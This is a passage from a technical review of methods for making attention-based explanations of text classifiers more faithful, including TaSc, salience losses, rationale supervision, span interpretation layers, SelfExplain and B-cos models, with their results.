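| Baseball or hockey posts | 90.9 (−14.1) | 91.4 (−43.2) | 91.5 (−66.0) |
| Film reviews | 88.3 (−13.4) | 87.1 (−43.3) | 87.5 (−26.5) |
| Anaemia | 92.4 (−22.4) | 91.3 (−27.6) | 89.7 (−37.7) |

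The classifiers lose little accuracy and depend much more on their weights. This removes one objection to attention, but it doesn't establish that the most heavily weighted word is the reason for the label. When equal weights replace the learned ones, the tied film-review model's F1 score falls to 30.9, well below what random guessing would give on balanced classes, so some of the drop may come from the model predicting one class too often. Tutek and Šnajder did not delete words or compare the weights with post-hoc methods. They also define the relevant words by a human reader's judgement, which Jacovi and Goldberg would call plausibility, and they concede that their method is not foolproof.

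The effect may not carry over to deeper models. Shuffling lowers the tied film-review model's score by 21.3 points with three LSTM layers, compared with 43.3 with one. BERT already has residual connections, and its pretraining consists largely of predicting masked words, yet Brunner and colleagues found that a token typically accounts for only about a tenth of its own final vector's sensitivity to the input. Another remedy for recurrent models is the Diversity LSTM, which discourages an encoder's vectors from resembling one another.

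### Scaling attention by a score without context

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, leave the encoder alone and multiply each attention weight by a second number:

$$c=\sum_i \alpha_i\,s_{x_i}h_i$$

The score $s_{x_i}$ depends only on which word is at position $i$, so "dull" has the same score in every text. This method is called task scaling, or TaSc. In the simplest version, Lin-TaSc, the model learns one number $u_i$ for each word in the vocabulary, multiplies the word's input vector by it, and adds up the entries of the result. Feat-TaSc learns a separate number for each entry of the vector, and Conv-TaSc passes the scaled vector through a small convolutional network before adding up the entries.

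They tested TaSc with five encoders on five classification tasks. One was BERT with an extra attention layer on top, so the results aren't about BERT's own attention maps. They used Serrano and Smith's removal test, but deleted words from the text instead of setting attention weights to zero. The table gives the average share of words deleted before the label changed, and lower is better.

| Encoder | Attention, ordinary | Attention, Lin-TaSc | Attention × gradient, ordinary | Attention × gradient, Lin-TaSc |
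|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| LSTM | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| GRU (another recurrent network) | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Convolutional | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Words processed separately | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Lin-TaSc improves attention times gradient much more than it improves attention alone. When Chrysostomou and Aletras deleted only the top word, raw attention did worse with Lin-TaSc than without it for every encoder except BERT. With the LSTM, for instance, the deletion changed the label for 4.8% of texts with Lin-TaSc, compared with 6.2% without it.

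The reason may be that a heat map of $\alpha_i$ leaves out $s_{x_i}$, which TaSc also uses to scale each token's contribution. If "of" has a weight of 0.60 and a score of 0.1, while "dull" has a weight of 0.30 and a score of 2, the products are 0.06 and 0.60, but the map still shades "of" twice as dark. The gradient with respect to $\alpha_i$ contains $s_{x_i}$ as a factor, so attention times gradient takes the score into account. TaSc is therefore better evidence for combining attention with gradients than for displaying attention by itself.

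Attention times gradient with Lin-TaSc needed fewer deletions than leave-one-out, gradient times input and integrated gradients in 40 of 50 combinations of task, encoder and attention function. For one BERT model on film reviews, the share deleted was 0.07, against 0.23 for leave-one-out and 0.43 for integrated gradients. For another BERT model on sentence sentiment, however, it was 0.55 with TaSc and 0.32 with leave-one-out. The comparison also favours TaSc because the post-hoc methods were applied to classifiers without it. Chrysostomou and Aletras report that these methods usually improved too when applied to classifiers with TaSc, so some of the advantage comes from the changed classifier rather than from attention.

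### A salience loss for transformers

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Enjoy the Salience*, turn to the attention inside transformers. Before training, they score the words of each text with TextRank, a method for finding keywords. It links words that occur within a short window of each other and gives a high score to words with well-connected neighbours:

$$\sigma_i=(1-d)+d\sum_{j\in \text{In}(i)}\frac{\sigma_j}{|\text{Out}(j)|}$$

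The sum runs over the neighbours of word $i$, each of which shares its own score among all its links, and $d$ is 0.85. After normalising the scores, they add a penalty for attention that departs from them:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\lambda\sum_i\alpha_i(\log\alpha_i-\log\sigma_i)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the last-layer reading CLS-A. The table again gives the share of tokens deleted before the label changed.

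| Task and model | Random order | Attention, ordinary | Attention, salience loss | Integrated gradients, ordinary | Integrated gradients, salience loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence sentiment, BERT | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| News topics, BERT | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment of tweets, BERT | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Clinical trial results, SciBERT | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
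| Reading comprehension, RoBERTa | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Training made the attention weights more faithful on four of the five tasks, by a wide margin on reading comprehension, but clearly less faithful on news topics. Classification scores fell by two points at most. These results are probably the best evidence that a transformer's own attention weights can be trained to be more faithful.

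TextRank doesn't use the label or the classifier to score words, so its scores can make attention more faithful only if the training also leads the classifier to rely on the words that TextRank ranks highly. Alternatively, the retrained classifiers may just change their labels more easily after any deletion. The improvement in integrated gradients on all five tasks fits either explanation. Chrysostomou and Aletras give only one set of figures for random deletion, so we can't tell the two explanations apart. They also chose $\lambda$ by running the deletion test on development data, which favours their method when the same test is used to evaluate it.

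The choice of prior makes a large difference. A target based on TF-IDF, which favours words that are frequent in one text but rare in the collection, left attention unchanged on news topics (0.43) and made it worse on tweets (0.48). A target based on each word's statistical association with the labels raised the figure for news topics to 0.67, which is no better than random deletion.

In another test, they trained new classifiers on only the most heavily weighted tokens. With the top 20%, the F1 score rose from 0.83 to 0.87 on sentence sentiment and from 0.48 to 0.53 on tweets, but did not rise on the other tasks. Pushing attention towards equal weights gave only 0.82 and 0.43 on those two tasks, so the gain came from TextRank's choice of words. This is still only indirect evidence of faithfulness, as is Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with a second network.

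The loss also changed which kinds of words mattered, as measured by attention times gradient. In sentence sentiment classification, punctuation and conjunctions such as "and" became less important. In the clinical trthe task, the function word "than" became more important, which makes sense because the task often depends on phrases like "higher than". But in news topic classification, unidentified symbols also became more important.

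### Noise tolerance as a training target

Feng, Lin and Ma (2023), in *Perturbation-based Self-supervised Attention for Attention Bias in Text Classification*, begin by criticising attention for favouring frequent words whether or not they matter. They support this with earlier work and example sentences, but don't count how often it happens. In one example, "better" and "free" usually appear in positive training texts, so a classifier gives them high weights even in an ironic sentence where the important word is "leave".

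Their solution takes the training target from the classifier itself. They train it normally, freeze it, and add random noise to the input vectors of all the tokens at once. The noise on token $i$ has a standard deviation of $\sigma_i$, which they adjust separately for every token of every text. Leaving out constants, they minimise

$$\lVert\tilde h-h\rVert_2^2+\lVert\tilde y-y\rVert_2^2-\lambda\sum_i\log\sigma_i$$

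where $h$ is the vector used for classification, $y$ is the prediction, and the tilde marks their values under noise. The first two terms penalise noise that disturbs the classifier, and the third rewards adding more. Tokens that the classifier hardly needs end up with a lot of noise, and sensitive tokens end up with little. Unlike deletion, this never leaves gaps in the text. The noise levels then become target attention weights:

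$$\tilde\alpha=\text{softmax}\Big(1-\frac{\sigma_i}{\max_j\sigma_j}\Big)$$

Suppose "of" tolerates noise of 1.0, "film" 0.8 and "dull" 0.2. The values entering the softmax are 0, 0.2 and 0.8, and the target attention weights are about 0.22, 0.27 and 0.50. Feng and colleagues then retrain the classifier with an added penalty, $\gamma\,\text{KL}(\tilde\alpha\,\|\,\alpha)$, for attention that differs from the target. They can repeat the procedure, but one round is usually enough.

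They tried two ways of supervising attention in transformers. In the first, they added an attention layer on top of BERT and supervised it. In the second, they averaged the attention of all heads and layers, reduced the result to one weight per token, and supervised those weights. The table gives average accuracy over seven sentence and document tasks.

| Model | Ordinary training | With noise-based target |
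|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention layer | 82.20 | 83.65 |
| BERT-base with extra attention layer | 90.41 | 90.86 |
| BERT-small, own attention | 88.53 | 89.92 |
| BERT-base, own attention | 91.71 | 92.55 |
| DeBERTa-base, own attention | 91.82 | 92.43 |
| ELECTRA-small, own attention | 90.74 | 91.79 |
| ELECTRA-base, own attention | 93.44 | 94.06 |

The gains are consistent but small for the larger transformers, and the results table has no margins of error. With the LSTM, targets based on gradients raised the average only to 82.53. The noise-based targets also beat SANA, a method that masks words to find the unimportant ones, by 1.11 points on film reviews and 1.37 on sentence sentiment. Gains were larger when the classifier judged sentiment towards one aspect of a product or service. For example, a memory network, an older type of attention model, improved from 79.89% to 83.98% on restaurant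 reviews.

Part of the gain may come from spreading attention more evenly rather than from finding the right words. The values entering the softmax lie between 0 and 1, so the largest target weight is at most about 2.7 times the smallest. In a 19-word sentence, no word can have a target weight above 0.13, compared with 0.05 if all were equal. The penalty therefore also pushes attention towards an even spread. The published comparisons don't test an equal-weight target, so they don't show how much this helps.

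The evidence about explanations consists of heat maps for a few chosen sentences. In one, the ordinary classifier gives more weight to frequent words such as "between" than to "romantic" and "doesn't", and it gets the sentiment wrong. Retraining lowers the weight on "between", raises it on "romantic" and "doesn't", and corrects the prediction. In another pair of sentences, the retrained classifier gives more weight to "but", a function word that often marks a change of sentiment, and again corrects the mistake.

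These examples suggest that classification improved, but they don't establish that the explanations did. The first heat map comes from a classifier that made a mistake, and its weight on "between" could accurately show what went wrong. The vector at "between" could also have held information from "romantic". Feng and colleagues did not delete words or compare the maps with human rationales, so their results cannot show whether the explanations improved. The noise levels are themselves an explanation of the original classifier. If they are accurate, one could display them directly without retraining.

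### Supervision by human rationales

A more direct method trains attention to match the words that people mark as reasons. Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot (2025), in *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders*, found that without such training, the attention weights of a recurrent model comparing two sentences only loosely matched the words people marked. About 73% of the marked words were nouns, verbs or adjectives. A simple rule that skipped stopwords and favoured words close in meaning to those in the other sentence matched people's choices better than attention did.

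Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, compared three ways to improve the match. Each adds a term $\lambda\mathcal{L}_a$ to the classification loss of a bidirectional LSTM:

- Regularisation penalises the entropy of the weights, $-\sum_i\alpha_i\log_L\alpha_i$ for a text of $L$ tokens, which concentrates attention on fewer words.
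- Semi-supervision penalises the divergence from an automatic map of nouns, verbs and adjectives. For single texts, the map weights each word by how often annotators marked it, so it still uses human rationales indirectly.
- Supervision rewards overlap with the human rationale for the text. It works on the attention scores before the softmax, because supervising the weights themselves failed.

The experiments used sentence pairs (e-SNLI), restaurant reviews (Yelp-Hat) and social media posts (HateXplain). Supervision and regularisation improved attention's agreement with people on all three, while semi-supervision had little effect on the social media posts. Supervision lowered classification performance on the sentence pairs, whose annotators had been told not to mark words that both sentences shared. Regularisation with $\lambda$ at 0.06 also lowered the F-score on e-SNLI, from 0.815 to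 about 0.793, and concentrated the attention for one sentence pair on "with" in the first sentence and "rug" in the second.

Nguyen and colleagues used LSTMs because their preliminary experiments with BERT-like models gave little hope of finding a single layer or head that looked plausible. Increasing the number of LSTM layers from one to three or five also made attention less plausible under all three methods, even though classification improved. Nguyen and colleagues therefore doubt that attention in deep transformers can be plausible.

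Supervision can nevertheless make a BERT head look plausible. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues trained the [CLS] weights of one head in BERT's eighth layer to match human rationales. They penalised the squared difference between the weights and the rationale, but only for posts labelled offensive or hateful. The table compares the result with ordinary BERT and the earlier supervised BERT from the benchmark *HateXplain* (2020). The overlap score counts an explanation as a match when it overlaps the human rationale by more than half.

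| Measure | Ordinary BERT | HateXplain's supervised BERT | One supervised head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, F1 | 0.674 | 0.687 | 0.682 |
| Overlap with human rationales, F1 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.539 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.424 | 0.417 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.057 | 0.160 | −0.013 |

Agreement with people quadrupled, while comprehensiveness stayed about the same or fell slightly. The highlighted words by themselves supported the prediction better than before, but removing them did not weaken the prediction any more. On Portuguese posts, the supervised head had a comprehensiveness of 0.454, compared with 0.909 for LIME on an ordinary Portuguese BERT.

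The comprehensiveness figures call for some caution. The supervised head seems to have highlighted fewer words than the annotators did, which could lower its score. The same head without supervision had an overlap of only 0.019, so the baseline may also be calculated from BERT's attention in a different way. *Learning to Explain* points out that redundant pathways in a network can preserve a prediction after important words are removed.

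Other details from Eilertsen and colleagues suggest that the improvement is partly in how the explanation looks. Results were nearly the same whichever upper-layer head they supervised. BERT-base has 143 other heads that the prediction can rely on, so one head can learn to put its weight on the expected words without determining the label. The classifier correctly labeled one friendly post containing a reclaimed slur as normal, even though the supervised head put over 99% of its weight on the slur. A heat map of those weights would look like a reason for the opposite label.

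### Agreement with people and faithfulness

Training attention to match human rationales can make it less faithful when the classifier uses a shortcut. In the data behind e-SNLI, words about animals and the outdoors are more common when the first sentence implies the second, so a classifier can use them to predict that label. Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot point out that a faithful attention map of such a classifier should look implausible to anyone unaware of this bias. Training the map to look plausible would hide the shortcut unless it also stopped the classifier from using it.

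Supervising attention sometimes seems to change the classifier itself. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, trained the last-layer attention of four transformers on human rationales and similar annotations. BERT's F1 score for detecting arguments on unfamiliar topics rose by 14%, which would be surprising if the training had changed only how the attention weights looked. But the average effect was positive in only 6 of 14 tasks for BERT, 8 for ModernBERT, 7 for Pythia and 6 for GPT-Neo. Ordinary BERT was also less confident of the correct label, on average, when given only the human rationale instead of the full text, so it was probably using words that people had not marked.

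Measurements of explanations for hate-speech classifiers give little reason to expect plausible explanations to be faithful. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.28 between a measure of agreement with human rationales and a graded version of comprehensiveness, which measures faithfulness. The correlation is too weak to show that plausible explanations are generally less faithful, but it doesn't support using one measure in place of the other.

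Some researchers consider the pursuit of plausibility an ethical problem, but *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) disputes this view. Supervision isn't the only way to get plausible explanations. In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) train a transformer to score its input tokens as it classifies, and report state-of-the-art agreement with human annotations without training on any.

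Training can also aim at faithfulness directly. According to Kamp and colleagues, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained the attention of models including Llama-2-7b with loss terms for criteria such as sufficiency, and did better than other ways of guiding the models. This suits the purpose better than training attention to imitate people or TextRank, but a classifier trained to score well on sufficiency needs a different test to show that its explanations are faithful.

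## The case for adding a self-explaining layer

An extra loss term can reward good attention weights, but it can't stop a classifier from basing its label on something else. *B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to training penalties in general, since they don't guarantee better explanations. The alternative is to build the classifier so that its label has to come from the displayed scores. For example, it can compute the label by adding up one score per word or phrase. Those scores are then the explanation, so nobody needs a separate method to estimate them.

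The attention layers of the early LSTM classifiers were close to self-explaining, since the output layer received only the weighted average of the word vectors. But the weights did not show how strongly each vector favoured a label, and each vector already contained information from neighbouring words. A better design needs scores that measure everything a vector adds to the prediction, and vectors that still correspond to the words the reader sees.

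### Weights for every span of text

*Self-Explaining Structures Improve NLP Models* (Sun, Fan and colleagues, 2020) adds an "interpretation layer" on top of RoBERTa. The layer scores every span, meaning any unbroken run of tokens, so that phrases get their own scores as well as words. Averaging word scores would ignore how the words combine. A text of $N$ tokens has $N(N+1)/2$ spans, so a 19-token sentence has 190 and a 179-token film review has 16,110.

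RoBERTa first reads the whole text and produces a final vector $h_i$ for each token. The vector for the span from token $i$ to token $j$ combines the vectors at its two ends:

$$h(i,j)=\tanh\big(W[\,h_i;\;h_j;\;h_i-h_j;\;h_i\odot h_j\,]\big)$$

The semicolons join the four vectors into one long vector, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The interpretation layer compares each span vector with a learned vector $\hat h$, turns the results into weights, and averages the span vectors:

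$$\alpha(i,j)=\frac{\exp(\hat h\cdot h(i,j))}{\sum_{k\le l}\exp(\hat h\cdot h(k,l))},\qquad \tilde h=\sum_{i\le j}\alpha(i,j)\,h(i,j)$$

The output layer multiplies $\tilde h$ by one learned vector $u_y$ per label and applies a softmax. The prediction therefore depends only on the weighted sum of the spans, and the explanation is the span with the largest weight.

With so many spans, the weights could easily spread too thinly to be useful. Sun and colleagues therefore trained the model to maximise

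$$\log p(y\mid x)+\lambda\sum_{i\le j}\alpha(i,j)^2$$

The sum of squares is largest when one span has all the weight and smallest when all spans have the same weight. A three-word text has six spans, so equal weights give a sum of 0.17, while a weight of 0.90 on one span and 0.02 on each of the others gives 0.81.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on film-review sentences with five sentiment classes (SST-5) and on sentence pairs (SNLI).

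| Model | SST-5 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 56.4 | 90.7 |
| RoBERTa-base, all spans weighted equally | 56.2 | 90.8 |
| RoBERTa-base, interpretation layer | 57.8 | 91.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 57.9 | 91.4 |
| RoBERTa-large, interpretation layer | 59.1 | 92.3 |

The layer improved accuracy by about one point on these tasks, but too strong a penalty removed the benefit. Accuracy on SST-5 was highest at $\lambda = 1.5$ and fell back to 56.4% at $\lambda = 5$.

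Sun and colleagues then compared the top spans with those from three other methods. One averaged gradient scores over each span, and another averaged last-layer [CLS] attention weights. The third was an older model by Lei and colleagues that selects words first and classifies the text using only those. Sun's team trained a classifier on full texts and tested it on the selected spans, did the reverse, or used spans for both. The figures are again percentages of correct answers.

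| Task | Training and test texts | Gradient | Attention | Select, then classify | Interpretation layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5 | Full, then spans | 34.1 | 32.5 | 35.2 | 38.4 |
| SST-5 | Spans, then full | 45.6 | 40.6 | 49.9 | 54.9 |
| SST-5 | Spans for both | 36.9 | 35.8 | 36.2 | 42.9 |
| SNLI | Full, then spans | 70.7 | 64.5 | 71.0 | 74.5 |
| SNLI | Spans, then full | 74.5 | 72.5 | 78.5 | 88.5 |
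| SNLI | Spans for both | 73.1 | 70.4 | 71.9 | 79.2 |

The interpretation layer scored best in every comparison, but the tests measure how informative a span is about the correct label. A span can be informative even if the original classifier didn't use it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a method could also score well just by selecting the whole text.

Span length probably gave the interpretation layer an advantage. The gradient and attention methods average token scores across a span. An average can't exceed its largest member, so choosing the span with the highest average should always return a single token. The published examples for these methods include longer spans, so the researchers presumably applied some further rule, but averaging still favours short spans. For one negative review, the interpretation layer chose "it lacks grandeur and that epic quality often associated with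 Stevenson's tale", while both averaging methods chose only "lacks grandeur". The longer span gives a second classifier more information, whichever words the first one relied on.

The layer also agreed better with human rationales, which is evidence of plausibility. Its token-level F1 score on film reviews was 0.314, compared with 0.142 for attention. An attack on a bidirectional LSTM with the same layer comes closer to testing faithfulness. Sun and colleagues paraphrased the most heavily weighted span by translating it into German and back. Accuracy on film reviews fell from 84.9% to 0.9%, while the best attack that swapped single words reduced it to 2.0%. The classifier was clearly sensitive to changes in those spans, but paraphrasing a long span changes more of the text than swapping a word does. Paraphrasing random spans of the same length would have separated the effect of the span's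 weight from the effect of changing more text.

The displayed weights also omit part of the calculation. As in Tutek and Šnajder's analysis of LSTM classifiers, the score for label $y$ is a sum of terms, here $\alpha(i,j)\,\big(u_y\cdot h(i,j)\big)$ for each span. A span with a weight of 0.5 and a bracketed value of 0.2 contributes 0.1. A span with a weight of 0.2 and a bracketed value of −3 contributes −0.6, so it matters more and counts against the label. Sun and colleagues show only $\alpha(i,j)$, which would rank the wrong span first and hide the sign. Showing the whole term would fix this with almost no extra work.

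### Phrase scores and retrieved training phrases

*SELFEXPLAIN* (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) also scores phrases, but it uses a parser to find the grammatical phrases in the sentence, such as "the good soup". A phrase's vector $u_j$ is the average of its tokens' final vectors in RoBERTa or the related transformer XLNet. The [CLS] vector $u_S$ represents the whole sentence, and the classifier computes its label from $u_S$ alone.

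The local layer estimates what the label probabilities would be without each phrase:

$$s_j=\text{softmax}\big(W_v\,[g(u_j)-g(u_S)]+b_v\big),\qquad r_j=p_c-s_{j,c}$$

The function $g$ sets negative entries to zero, $p_c$ is the classifier's probability for the predicted label $c$, and $s_{j,c}$ is the estimated probability of the same label without phrase $j$. If the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 and the estimate without "dull" is 0.35, "dull" has a relevance of 0.55.

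The global layer looks for explanations in the training data. It keeps a store of all the phrases from the training texts, each represented by the average of its words' input vectors, and retrieves the five or ten that are most similar to $u_S$. For a review that complains about "the lack of a compelling or comprehensible narrative", it retrieved "empty theatres" and "tumble weed". Training adds a loss for each layer to the classification loss:

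$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_Y+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_G+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_L$$

$\mathcal{L}_Y$ is the ordinary loss. The other two terms train the global layer to predict the correct label from a weighted sum of the retrieved phrases, and the local layer to predict it from a weighted sum of the $s_j$. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 0.1.

SelfExplain doesn't compute its label from its explanations, so deleting its local and global explanation layers after training would leave every prediction unchanged. Rajagopal and colleagues checked whether each layer's label matched the classifier's. On two-class sentiment, agreement was 96.6% for the local layer and 100% for the global one. But two calculations can produce the same label in different ways, so this agreement doesn't show that the phrase scores are faithful.

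The local loss also seems to conflict with the intended meaning of the scores. It trains the $s_j$ to jointly predict the correct label, although each is supposed to describe the text with a phrase missing. As they all get closer to the correct label, the relevance scores shrink, even for phrases that matter.

Like the interpretation layer, SelfExplain kept or slightly improved accuracy on most tasks. On two-class sentiment, XLNet's accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.6% and RoBERTa's from 94.8% to 95.1%. To test sufficiency, Rajagopal and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on the explanations alone, limited to about 20% of the text. The classifier reached 84% accuracy with SelfExplain's local phrases, 81% with the words [CLS] attended to most, and at most 70% with a gradient method.

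The new classifier reached 93% with the retrieved training phrases and 90% with the full text. An explanation of what the first classifier found in the text shouldn't give a second classifier more information than the text itself does. The retrieved phrases probably restate the predicted label, as "empty theatres" does for a negative review.

Human evaluations of SelfExplain measured how plausible and useful its explanations were. In the larger test, 14 graduate students in computer science rated explanations for 50 film-review sentences. SelfExplain did 32% better than the baselines (a gradient method and influence functions, which find influential training texts) at adequately justifying the prediction and 29% better at being easy to understand. It also scored higher for trust. In the smaller test, three people tried to guess the classifier's output for 16 sentences, and the explanations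 improved their guesses by 22% on average.

The most direct evidence of faithfulness is that removing the top local phrases from 50 sentences lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 14%. Without also removing random phrases of similar length for comparison, it's hard to know how much of the drop came from choosing the right ones. Some of the top phrases look odd. When Rajagopal and colleagues slightly changed "a very charming and often affecting journey" and added "of people" at the end, "of people" became one of the top phrases.

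### Mixing beneath the added layer

The main objection to putting an explanatory layer on top of a transformer is that the encoder has already mixed information from different words by the time the layer assigns its weights. A weight on a span of final vectors therefore has the same problem as a weight on a single vector. For example, "of people" isn't a good reason to call a film charming, but the vectors at those two words may have held information from "charming".

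Sun and colleagues' layer depends on the encoder mixing information between tokens. It builds a span's vector from the vectors of the two end tokens, so the words between them can affect it only if the encoder has copied their information to the ends. For "it lacks grandeur", the layer uses the vectors at "it" and "grandeur", and information about "lacks" has to reach those vectors through the encoder. The encoder doesn't stop information at the edge of the span, so words outside the span can affect its vector in the same way.

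In one example from Sun and colleagues, the classifier labels a review negative that begins "Though everything might be literate and smart" and then complains that the film "never took off". The interpretation layer selects the opening clause, and Sun and colleagues praise it for catching "though", which signals a reversal. But the complaint comes after the selected span, and the vector at "though" or "smart" may well contain it. The selected words therefore don't show whether the classifier relied on "though" or on the complaint.

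Sun and colleagues make much the same argument against other methods. They write that networks are too entangled for anyone to isolate a span's information in the intermediate layers, so only gradients with respect to the input avoid this problem. But their own span vectors come from the encoder's last layer.

The penalty for spread-out weights encourages the model to concentrate on one span, but not to choose the right one. If the encoder has copied the evidence for the label to many positions, the model can predict the label from almost any span. Training with equal instead of learned weights lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points on SST-5 and 0.9 on SNLI, which suggests that many spans did carry the evidence.

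Medical coding is a larger-scale example. Its classifiers assign diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital records, often through label attention, an added layer that gives each code its own weights over the encoder's token vectors. *Beyond Label Attention* (2024) collected 12,891 stopwords that such a layer had marked as highly relevant to a code. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a vector into a small number of active features, to look for the code's meaning in the vector at each stopword, something a reader cannot do from a highlighted "of" alone.

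One way to avoid the objection is to limit what the classifier can read. In the select-then-classify design, one network selects some of the words and another receives only those, so no information from the discarded words can reach the classifier through mixing. Wang and colleagues point out that both parts are still neural networks, so neither the selection nor the use of the selected words is transparent. The selecting network has also read the whole text, so its choice of words can convey information about the label. The same idea could be applied to Sun and colleagues' layer by encoding every span separately, but a 19-token sentence would then require 190 runs of the encoder.

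### A network that becomes one linear map

B-cos language models avoid the objection in a different way. Their layers mix the words freely, but the contribution of each word's input vector to the final score can still be calculated exactly. Wang and colleagues adapted the method from image classifiers.

In a simple linear classifier, the score for a label is $w\cdot x$, so each input's contribution is its value times its weight. A transformer isn't linear, but for any one text its calculation has approximately the form

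$$f(x)=W(x)\,x+b(x)$$

where $W(x)$ and $b(x)$ change from text to text. Attention fits this form too. Once the attention weights for a text are known, a head's output is just a weighted sum of transformed token vectors. In an ordinary network, however, the constant part $b(x)$ belongs to no particular word, and $W(x)$ tends to be noisy.

The B-cos design removes all the constants, including those in the normalisation layers, and drops the tanh function that BERT's classification head normally uses. It also replaces each linear unit $w\cdot x+b$ with

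$$\text{B-cos}(x;w)=\hat w\cdot x\;\,|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1}$$

Here $\hat w$ is $w$ scaled to length 1, and the cosine measures how closely the input's direction matches that of $w$. With $B=1$ this is an ordinary linear unit without a constant term. With a larger $B$, inputs that match the weights poorly contribute less. For two inputs of length 2 with cosines of 0.9 and 0.3, an ordinary unit gives 1.8 and 0.6. Setting $B=1.5$ changes the outputs to about 1.71 and 0.33, which raises the ratio between them from 3 to about 5. Training therefore pushes the weights towards patterns that matter for the task.

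Every layer now multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on the text, so the whole network reduces to a single matrix applied to the input vectors. Token $i$'s contribution to a label's score is the dot product of its input vector $x_i$ with the part of that matrix for that token and label, and the contributions add up exactly to the score. Each contribution has a sign, is specific to a label, and belongs to a token as it was before the layers mixed in information from other tokens. The attention weights are one factor in this calculation, along with the value vectors and all the later layers.

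Wang and colleagues made these changes to pretrained BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa models, then trained them on each task. The table compares the BERT version with post-hoc methods applied to an ordinary BERT classifier. Comprehensiveness is given in percentage points, averaged over nine cutoffs from the top 10% of tokens to the top 90%. For the pointing score, the researchers joined pieces of text from different classes and measured the percentage of each class's positive score that fell on the correct piece.

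| Method | Comprehensiveness: news topics | Film reviews | Hate speech | Pointing: news topics | Film reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 24.4 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Gradient × input | 15.3 | 18.3 | 19.2 | 45.4 | 49.4 | 47.2 |
| Sequential integrated gradients | 27.0 | 29.3 | 37.3 | 64.8 | 59.1 | 66.4 |
| LIME | 45.0 | 51.5 | 22.6 | 80.3 | 60.2 | 57.6 |
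| DecompX (propagation through the layers) | 52.2 | 57.9 | 44.9 | 84.5 | 63.3 | 66.8 |
| Shapley value sampling | 44.0 | 58.3 | 44.9 | 82.9 | 71.3 | 67.2 |
| B-cos | 64.2 | 74.2 | 59.7 | 87.9 | 70.4 | 77.6 |

B-cos beat the best post-hoc method by 12 to 16 points on comprehensiveness. It also had the best sufficiency on all three tasks. Its sufficiency values were all negative, meaning the classifier was more confident when it saw only the top tokens than when it saw the full text. Shapley sampling did slightly better than B-cos on the pointing score for film reviews. Attention gets 50 on the pointing score by default because its weights are the same for every class.

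The comparison involves two different classifiers, however, and the B-cos model may react more strongly when tokens are missing. In Wang and colleagues' ablation study on hate speech, gradient times input had a comprehensiveness of 19.2 on ordinary BERT but 44.9 on the B-cos model. The contributions $W(x)x$ from ordinary BERT also scored 44.9, about the same as DecompX and Shapley sampling. The advantage therefore seems to come largely from the changed classifier. Even so, on the same B-cos model, the exact contributions scored 59.7 compared with 44.9 for gradient times input, which is good evidence for the method itself.

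Training BERT with Chrysostomou and Aletras's salience loss narrowed B-cos's lead in comprehensiveness over the best post-hoc method on all three tasks, to about 5 points on news topics, 9 on film reviews and 1 on hate speech. On hate speech, the best post-hoc method by comprehensiveness was DecompX, but its sufficiency was much worse than that of B-cos (13.2 compared with −4.9).

Five annotators also rated explanations for 50 news texts and 50 social media posts on a scale from 1 to 5. They found the B-cos explanations easier to understand than those of three strong post-hoc methods, and they agreed with the B-cos explanations more. Both differences were statistically significant. Computing the contributions takes 0.08 seconds per text, compared with 0.76 for DecompX and 37 for Shapley sampling.

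Accuracy falls more than it does with the added layers. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 91.0%, though another 20 rounds of pretraining raised it to 92.9%. Wang and colleagues report a loss of about one percentage point on the other two tasks, but their ablation figures for hate speech show a drop from 80.8% to 78.6%.

The design can also make a classifier more biased. Annotators marked 49% of posts containing the word "black" as toxic. Ordinary BERT labelled 53% of them toxic, compared with 57% for the B-cos model with $B$ at 1.5 and 74% with $B$ at 2.5. Faithful explanations do make it easier to spot when a model uses a word as a shortcut.

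Even when word contributions sum exactly to the output, a word's contribution may not equal the effect of removing it, because the matrix $W(x)$ changes with the text. For $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), an exact sum can assign the whole output to either input, although setting either one to zero makes the output zero. A B-cos model's architecture determines how the output is divided among the inputs. In attention layers, it credits tokens for the values they supply but not for their role in setting the attention weights.

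Phrases are also still difficult. Wang and colleagues found that the total score for "not good" usually has the right sign, but the score for "good" alone is sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

### Agreement and validity

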